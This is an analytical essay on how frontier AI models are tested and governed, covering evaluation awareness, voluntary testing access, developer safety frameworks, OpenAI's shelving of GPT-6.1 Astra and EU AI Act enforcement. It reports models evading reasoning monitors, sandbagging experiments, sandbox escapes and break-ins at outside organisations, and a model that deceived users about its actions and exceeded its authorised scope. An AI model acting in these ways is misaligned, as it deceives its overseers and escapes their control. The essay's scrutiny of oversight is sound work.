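The best-known evidence that testing schedules are shrinking is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. People testing GPT-4 before its release in 2023 had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. For o3, two years later, some testers had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had automated many tests and found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

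Automation reasonably justifies short testing periods for benchmarks, which a computer can run overnight, but less so for work that depends on people trying something, failing and thinking of something else. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours, which would fit into a week, but there was not enough time to check the repair.

Outside testers are also short of staff. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its limited capacity can delay a measurement until some time after a model's release, or cause it to skip the model entirely. A longer testing period before release would not help much if testers had no staff available.

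### Models that recognise a test

More testing time may not help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests reveal, and that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In November 2026 it reported still more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which in some tests was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

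Making the test look more like ordinary use is an obvious remedy, but it is difficult. When AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside a closed test environment, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of a human operator and a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite initial countermeasures.

If a model can tell it is being tested, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence that it won't deceive its users. This awareness matters less when testers want to know whether the model can write an exploit, unless it deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. None of these findings shows a frontier model sandbagging to hide a dangerous skill.

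Testers might not notice if a model underperformed on purpose. In an exercise that AISI published in December 2025, one team trained some models to do this, and another team could not reliably identify them with ten detection methods. Further training on correct answers did bring out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, which produced false alarms. This method also requires the developer to let testers retrain the model, which is much more access than they need to send it questions.

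METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating mildly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse misbehaviour. METR might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since training could have taught that model to avoid detection. Determining whether a model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional test before release does not provide.

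### Results without a pass mark

Test results have no required consequences unless a standard sets them. When AISI found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack in three out of ten attempts, no rule set a success rate above which Anthropic could not release a model. Anthropic had already decided to restrict the model for its own reasons. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the next model to complete such an attack, to the public.

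The institutes describe their influence as advisory. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of CAISI's agreements, and the UK government says that AISI's findings help companies strengthen safeguards and decide about deployment. According to Anthropic, CAISI praised Fable 5's safeguards, but the praise was not tied to a scale, so outsiders cannot tell how much weaker the safeguards could have been and still received it.

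Developers can attach a consequence to a test themselves. OpenAI runs what it calls a blocking alignment evaluation before its own staff can start using a model like GPT-6 Astra. METR compared its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol with the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework and judged that the model did not meet that threshold. A government institute could make the same comparison with any threshold a developer has published and say whether it agrees with the company.

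Governments have reasons to be careful about setting a pass mark. Estimates of one model's time horizon ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours, so a precise limit would be largely arbitrary. Developers might also train for the test, and officials who passed a model would share the blame if it later caused harm. These are good arguments against relying on one score, but much weaker ones against requiring a developer to fix a universal jailbreak and let testers confirm the fix before launch.

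Publishing test results could also put pressure on developers, but much of the evidence is private or doesn't name the model. Raconteur counted only two detailed evaluations from AISI, alongside results for 22 unnamed models. AISI identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours in 1.8 million attempts to break those models' safeguards or make them perform illicit tasks, about one for every 29 attempts. Because the models are unnamed, a hospital could not use that figure to choose between two of them. AISI named more models in 2026, while CAISI stopped publishing its reports. ABC News says members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped.

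### Whether voluntary access works better

Supporters of the voluntary system argue that companies share more with a partner than with a regulator. A developer that feared a fine might have its lawyers approve every answer, hand over only what the law required and keep quiet about embarrassing incidents. The access testers already have supports this view. Developers have given them models without safeguards, unfinished classifiers and private reasoning, and OpenAI told METR about misconduct that outsiders could not have discovered. METR itself favours trying out such arrangements without the burden of formal oversight.

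METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, and a company with a more damaging result to hide might do so.

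Voluntary access can also disappear at short notice. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to secure American systems first. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. The administration then dropped its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites a Telegraph report of 11 October. For roughly two weeks, access for AISI, one of the world's most experienced testing teams, had depended on another country's government, and AISI had no legal right to insist on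 it.

Voluntary cooperation is therefore easier to defend as a way to get deeper access from willing developers than as a way to ensure that tests happen at all. A law could guarantee testers access to a model for a minimum number of weeks and leave deeper access to agreement. Companies might then offer only the minimum, but that would still be an improvement for any model that testers would otherwise not have seen before its release.

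## Safety standards that developers set for themselves

Government testers report results without setting a pass mark, but a developer can set one for itself. Leading companies have tried to do this in safety frameworks, which are published plans that link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early frameworks. All three set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards fell short, and they typically called for tests during training, before release and after release.

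A company can write a safety framework before it has the model, because the framework describes abilities that would be dangerous in any model. The company sets capability thresholds, chooses tests for them, states which safeguards must be in place once a model reaches a threshold, and names the people who decide whether those safeguards are good enough. In practice, companies have set the thresholds early and left much of the rest until a model reached one.

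### OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best-documented example. Under the company's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. One is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI applied this threshold to Astra more than a year after setting it.

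OpenAI had to improvise more in its testing. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen material from the test in training, so it built a new set of 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. The threshold refers to "many" systems, but OpenAI's published examples cover only a few, so the company had to extrapolate and erred on the side of caution.

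| Part of the standard | In place before Astra | Added while Astra was in development |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The wording of Critical | |
| Test | ExploitBench | The 20 newer flaws |
| Safeguards | A duty to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, during development as well as at release | Stricter isolation for training, wider monitoring, and a test of whether the model attacks the systems around it |
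| Sign-off | An advisory group recommends, leadership decides, a board committee oversees | |

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also stopped some frontier training for two weeks, after a different OpenAI model escaped from a test environment in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI paused its larger training runs for longer while it wrote stricter requirements for them, and restarted the largest on 28 August. On 1 September it declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later, first to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*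 (2026).

The threshold worked as intended, since OpenAI slowed down when a model approached it. But the framework doesn't define how much protection is sufficient. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for help with hacking, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59 per cent. Nobody outside the company can tell whether 85 per cent would have delayed the launch. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that month because it considered it outdated, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

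Anthropic had no equivalent threshold for Claude Mythos Preview in April and restricted the model based on its own judgement of the danger. Its August 2026 risk report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but does not assess cyberattacks separately.

### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its published version history (Anthropic, 2026) begins in September 2023 and lists seven revisions up to May 2026. The most important, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, as saying that with this version the company abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The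 new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it would like all developers to be required to do.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, sets out the company's main reason, which is that the total risk depends on all frontier developers. If Anthropic slowed down to add safeguards and its rivals did not, less careful companies would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose much of its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also thought the old policy gave the people who assess a model a reason to find that it hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one brought demanding duties.

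Companies reasonably worry about rivals, but a standard set in advance loses much of its value if a company intends to keep it only if its competitors do too, because outsiders cannot use it to predict what the company will do. Another remedy for the incentive problem is to let somebody outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Smaller revisions can matter too. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026, two weeks before Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the change was meant to track the threat of concern more closely. A change so close to a launch may have an innocent explanation, because staff learn most about a threshold's faults when they apply it to a new model. But readers need to know whether that model would have crossed the old threshold, which a company can show by publishing its results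 under both wordings.

Both companies also have a threshold for models that automate AI research. METR had judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated version of its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this review on 5 November, nearly four months after that date. Anthropic can still act on its own reading of an early warning, but the warning is less useful to outsiders who must wait that long for a second opinion.

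### Late system cards

A framework commits a developer to a procedure, and outsiders can use the system card to check whether the developer followed it. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental", and published a short first model card (its name for a system card) about three weeks later. Google treated the card as due at general availability. Since the public could already use the model, the label mostly determined when Google's self-imposed duty to report began.

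Later practice is better on this point. OpenAI promised to publish Astra's system card on launch day, and it now describes publishing a card as part of releasing its leading models. A card on launch day lets customers read about the risks before they rely on a model, but it comes too late for outside experts to object before the release.

Anthropic publishes its risk reports on a schedule rather than when it launches a model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) explains that they appear every three to six months, and that the 186-page August report revealed an internal model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Unlike system cards, the risk reports cover models that never go on sale, but the public gets the information late. The report published on 14 August covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, so employees had been using the strongest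 one for at least a month before the public learned of it.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, in October 2026. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. On 28 September, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the company had dropped the release because of what its researchers found in internal tests.

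Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorization. It would go ahead with a task without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. A coding agent with both faults could change a company's live database without asking, then report that it had only read the data.

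Before the decision, OpenAI had already set a public baseline. On 1 September it described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model to date and emphasised that the model stayed within its authorised scope. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the benchmark, while GPT-6 Astra never did. After publicising results like these, OpenAI would have found it awkward to release a successor that was more capable and less obedient. The framework was another reason not to release such a model, because at the Critical level OpenAI has to guard against a model's own unauthorised actions as well as against criminals who use it.

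So a standard set in advance did stop a release. The standard was relative, requiring the new model to be at least as trustworthy as the old one. A developer can apply such a rule without agreeing on an absolute pass mark, and the rule becomes stricter with each improvement. It would be of little use if the old model were unsafe. People could also dispute whether a model passes if it improves on nine tests and does worse on the tenth, because the published framework does not specify how large a decline is acceptable.

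Cancelling the release probably also hurt OpenAI's business less than it might appear. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before, so customers already had a new product to buy. Shelving a model would be harder for a company whose best public model was a year old and whose rival had just overtaken it. Even so, Zeff calls the cancellation a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety, and OpenAI deserves credit for that.

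### Reviews between stages

OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a review between each stage of a model's life and the next. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model moves from research to staff use, and from staff use to the public, only after a review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, the company can stop training or abandon the release.

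Before staff can use a model outside its isolated environment, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor. For example, a model is easier to monitor if it writes its intention to cheat in its reasoning. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of real work in Codex to see how the new model would behave. Before public release, the model goes through further tests, attacks by automated systems and, if it is among the most capable, outside testing. OpenAI also reviews the alerts that its monitors raised while staff were using the model.

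It starts so early because alignment alone cannot yet be relied on to prevent harm during research. Incidents in 2026 support this. In one, on 20 September, a model in training used a fault in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A central control system can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. The automatic stop may matter more than the faster manual one, because in September people knew something was wrong before they stopped the job.

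### Safety cases

OpenAI would like these reviews to be based on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. An engineer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and attaches evidence to each. A reviewer can then challenge a single claim and see how much of the argument depends on it.

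In its August risk report, Anthropic argues that harm from misaligned models is unlikely. It claims, among other things, that its models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from several other kinds of misalignment. If the claim about hidden capabilities is wrong, tests of what the models can do become less trustworthy, and the argument depends more on the claims about safeguards.

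A company could set part of this standard before training by listing the claims it will have to support and the evidence that would disprove each one. For OpenAI's network controls, that evidence might be one successful escape during a month of attempts by its own strongest models. Only the review is required for now. In its September guidelines on frontier training, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

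### METR's review of Anthropic's July assessment

On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside check on part of Anthropic's report on its models as of 15 July. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR says it changed none of its own conclusions during that process.

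Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also believed that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

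This agreement is less reassuring than it appears. If the risk is low because the models have limited ability, each improvement reduces the margin of safety, and an assessment from July is weak evidence about a model released in November.

The review appeared 97 days after the date it covered and 67 days after Anthropic's own report. Earlier checks were also late. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined a document about Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic shared on 3 March, weeks after the model's public release. METR also reviewed the February risk report, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. These reviews came too late to affect the release of the models they covered, though they could improve the next report.

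Closer access may shorten the delay. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff office space, company hardware and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, but it can redact confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate reason, but readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

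### Whether developers should set the rules

The argument for letting developers set the first safety rules is that they know more about their models and can act faster than regulators. They can watch a model during training, months before a regulator sees it, and stop a training run without asking permission. OpenAI slowed Astra and dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. A legislature writing the same rules in 2024 would probably have got the technical details wrong.

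A developer may know more about its models than anyone else and still overlook a risk. Anthropic's February report rated one risk from its models as very low. The company later raised the rating to low because it had overlooked the platforms where contractors chat with models to help train them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the correction, for which Anthropic deserves credit. A reviewer who had read only the February report could hardly have found a danger it left out, which is a good argument for putting outside reviewers inside the company.

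SE Gyges doubts that this will be enough, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the people it examines, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's October review is some evidence of its independence, since METR sharply criticised Anthropic while the company held a veto. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can call a risk report inadequate but cannot delay a launch until Anthropic writes a better one. OpenAI's outside assessors also work at the company's invitation.

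Competition puts the most pressure on voluntary standards, but developers sometimes slow down despite it. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough to make a slowdown unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were expected to go public and might now release models on different schedules. OpenAI accepted that disadvantage for a few weeks. Anthropic's confidence seems less justified after METR's finding about its monitoring.

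Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier raises the bar for everyone. He lists choices such as delaying Mythos and filtering biological requests very strictly. These are real sacrifices, and a rival might copy them. But Anthropic justified version 3.0 of its policy by arguing against stopping alone. This is a reason to doubt that setting an example will be enough when the sacrifice required is greatest.

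OpenAI says it wants Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on capability. Laws in California and the EU already require large developers to have safety frameworks, and New York's will follow on 1 January 2027. A law can draw on what developers know without letting them waive the resulting rules. For example, it could let each company draft its own thresholds and tests, but apply any weaker version only to models whose training begins after the change. This would prevent a company from weakening a threshold for a model about to launch, while still letting it correct a bad one.

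## The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and their later enforcement

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced AI models to assess and reduce the risks from them, but for the first year it gave nobody the power to investigate or punish a breach. The Act is a broad law that also covers AI used in hiring and policing. The strictest rules in its chapter on general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model above its computing threshold. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers.

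### How the dates apply to three OpenAI models

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the Act |
| 2 August 2025 | Binding date for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement date: the Commission can investigate, order changes and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Binding date for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

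According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act's chapter on general-purpose models and most of its chapter on penalties applied from 2 August 2025. Article 101, which lets the Commission fine developers of these models, was postponed. The Commission's powers to investigate these developers also did not apply until 2026.

OpenAI's o3 was on the EU market before August 2025. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported that suppliers of such older models have until 2027 to adapt them. If OpenAI withdraws o3 before then, it will never have to bring the model into compliance. This concession is fairly harmless for hosted models, because the best models of early 2025 will be far behind the frontier by August 2027.

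OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The Act's duties applied to the model from that day, and the AI Office could already enforce them.

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July 2026, so the duties applied to it at release, but the AI Office did not gain its enforcement powers until 2 August, 24 days later. If a developer released a model in that period without assessing its risks and still had not done so on 2 August, the Commission could act on the continuing breach. A developer that had corrected the fault by then would have a good argument against a fine, since Article 101 did not yet apply during the breach.

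### What a developer must do before release

The Act states most of these duties in general terms, and independent experts drafted the Code of Practice to supply the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must prove in some other way that it complies. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act* counts more than 25 signatories, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic has also signed, while Meta has not. Companies that stay outside can expect more questions from the Commission, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

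The first step, notification, binds every developer because it is in the Act itself. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Developers usually learn this before training ends because they have to reserve computing power for large training runs in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative.

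The other steps are in the Code's chapter on safety and security, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. A signatory must write a safety framework like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic already had. For each main risk, the framework must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far. A company that later changes its framework must record how and why.

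The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

Before release, the company must also complete a full risk assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable with a margin for error. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Signatories promise to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable.

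The last document is the Model Report, which gives the AI Office the explanation and evidence for that decision. It is due by the time the company places the model on the market. The company can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay.

Suppose a company learns on 1 March 2027 that a planned training run will exceed the threshold, notifies the Commission on the last permitted day, and releases the model on 1 June.

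| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | 15 March |
| Confirm the framework | 12 April |
| Give the AI Office the framework | 19 April |
| Finish the full risk assessment | Before the release on 1 June |
| Deliver the Model Report | 1 June |
| Deliver the full Model Report, if the company may delay it | 22 June |

If the company had learned of the threshold only on 10 May and notified the Commission that day, the two-week rule would have set the framework's deadline at 18 May.

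The interim report contains the company's reasons for finding the risks acceptable, the conditions under which those reasons would fail, and any developments that change the wider risk. The company can leave the test results, the description of the safeguards and the reports from outside evaluators for the full version. The AI Office may therefore receive the company's reasoning three weeks before the supporting evidence, while customers are already using the model.

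A company can submit its Model Report on the day of release and still be on time, and the Code gives the AI Office no time to read it first. Officials can study the company's framework in advance, but it may reach them only a week before the launch if the company uses every deadline. They then know the company's rules but not yet how the new model performed under them.

The Code is stricter about changes after release. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated report, it must finish the report and the new assessment before customers get the changed version. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

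### The AI Office's powers

Christoph describes three increasingly severe powers of the AI Office. It can demand documents, such as Model Reports and summaries of training data. If those are insufficient, or if the Act's panel of scientific experts raises an alert about systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give the evaluators access, which can include the source code. Finally, the office can order the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

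The Commission can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Christoph puts 3 per cent at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A developer that refuses access for an evaluation also risks a fine of up to 3 per cent, according to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*.

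*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes technical compliance dialogues as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". In these dialogues, officials and a developer discuss the developer's risk assessments and safeguards. The dialogues began in the grace year, and the Commission expected to continue or intensify them after August 2026. A more formal dialogue can end with the developer offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. The EU's competition authorities settle many cases in a similar way.

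A developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, points out that the Act requires an assessment before sale for AI systems used in areas such as employment and law enforcement, but not for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the requests as preliminary to any formal investigation.

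By then the Commission also had specific incidents to ask about, including the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Officials quoted in Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before telling the public.

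On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents became public in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office sent them because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission sent further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder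 to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The first legal difficulty for any case is that the incidents happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. The Commission could answer that a company's duty to manage risk starts during development, as the Code states. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment. The Commission's argument would be easier to make if the company was already selling the model in the EU when it ran the tests.

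The other difficulty is that both companies disclosed the incidents before 2 August. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the Digital SME Alliance, a trade group for small technology firms, called this "an uncomfortable coincidence". The November questions suggest a way around the problem, because an investigation of what the companies changed afterwards would cover conduct since the powers began.

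Soares also quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early. She said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months in, the Commission had sent many questions but opened no formal investigation of either company. It was also under pressure from Washington. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law.

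### The Commission's attempts to get access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, eight months into the grace year. Britain had no law comparable to the EU's, but its AI Security Institute published its own tests of the model within six days. The EU had no access to the model despite its law. Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model, and only Germany's confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic. The German agency had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

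Anthropic did not break the Act by withholding access from the Commission, because the Commission's power to demand it only began in August. Lawyers also disagreed about whether the Act's other duties covered the model. The law firm CMS thought it was unclear whether the EU had authority over a model with such limited availability, and that Anthropic could probably rely on the research exemption. Farrell argued that the Act applies as early as pre-training if the developer plans to sell the model in the EU. If Farrell is right, the AI Office could have asked for Anthropic's risk assessment in April, but could not have forced the company to answer.

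The Commission therefore had to negotiate. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that by 11 May the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without getting access, while OpenAI had offered access to its own cybersecurity model unprompted. Anthropic also declined to attend a hearing in the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Regnier's warning that the Commission would make sure it got access "if needed" once its powers began in August.

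After a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Bloomberg reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. An ENISA official said the agency did not have the model, though some press reports implied that it did. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains that the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, so Anthropic was not responsible for all of the delay. Then the US export controls took Mythos 5 offline, and for a time after the controls ended, only approved American organisations could use it.

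On 10 September, 156 days after Anthropic's announcement, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA could use the model only for defence and did not get the newer version, 5.1. By comparison, ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its launch.

The access came 39 days after the Commission gained its powers. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement. Anthropic made its offer two months before the powers began, but after Regnier had publicly said they were coming. The prospect of enforcement may have helped, but there is little sign that the existing duties did.

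The summary of training data is a better test than Mythos, because the Act may not have covered Mythos, while developers of new general-purpose models have clearly had to produce the summary since August 2025. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an AI Office official said in March 2026 that some smaller developers had been forthcoming, but larger ones had hesitated to share information, even through this mandatory summary. The Commission therefore got meetings and some documents while the duty was binding but not enforced, but the companies decided how much to share.

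### The Digital Omnibus and late technical standards

The EU treated high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and law enforcement, differently. Their developers must have them assessed before sale. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. By then, developers were supposed to have harmonised standards, which are detailed technical specifications that a company can follow to show that it complies with a law. But the standards were not ready, and neither were some of the bodies and procedures for the assessments.

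In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would have delayed the high-risk duties until as late as December 2027, depending on when the standards were ready. Agence Europe's *NGOs and civil society urge European Commission not to postpone implementation* had reported in September 2025 that 31 organisations had asked the Commission to keep to the original timetable.

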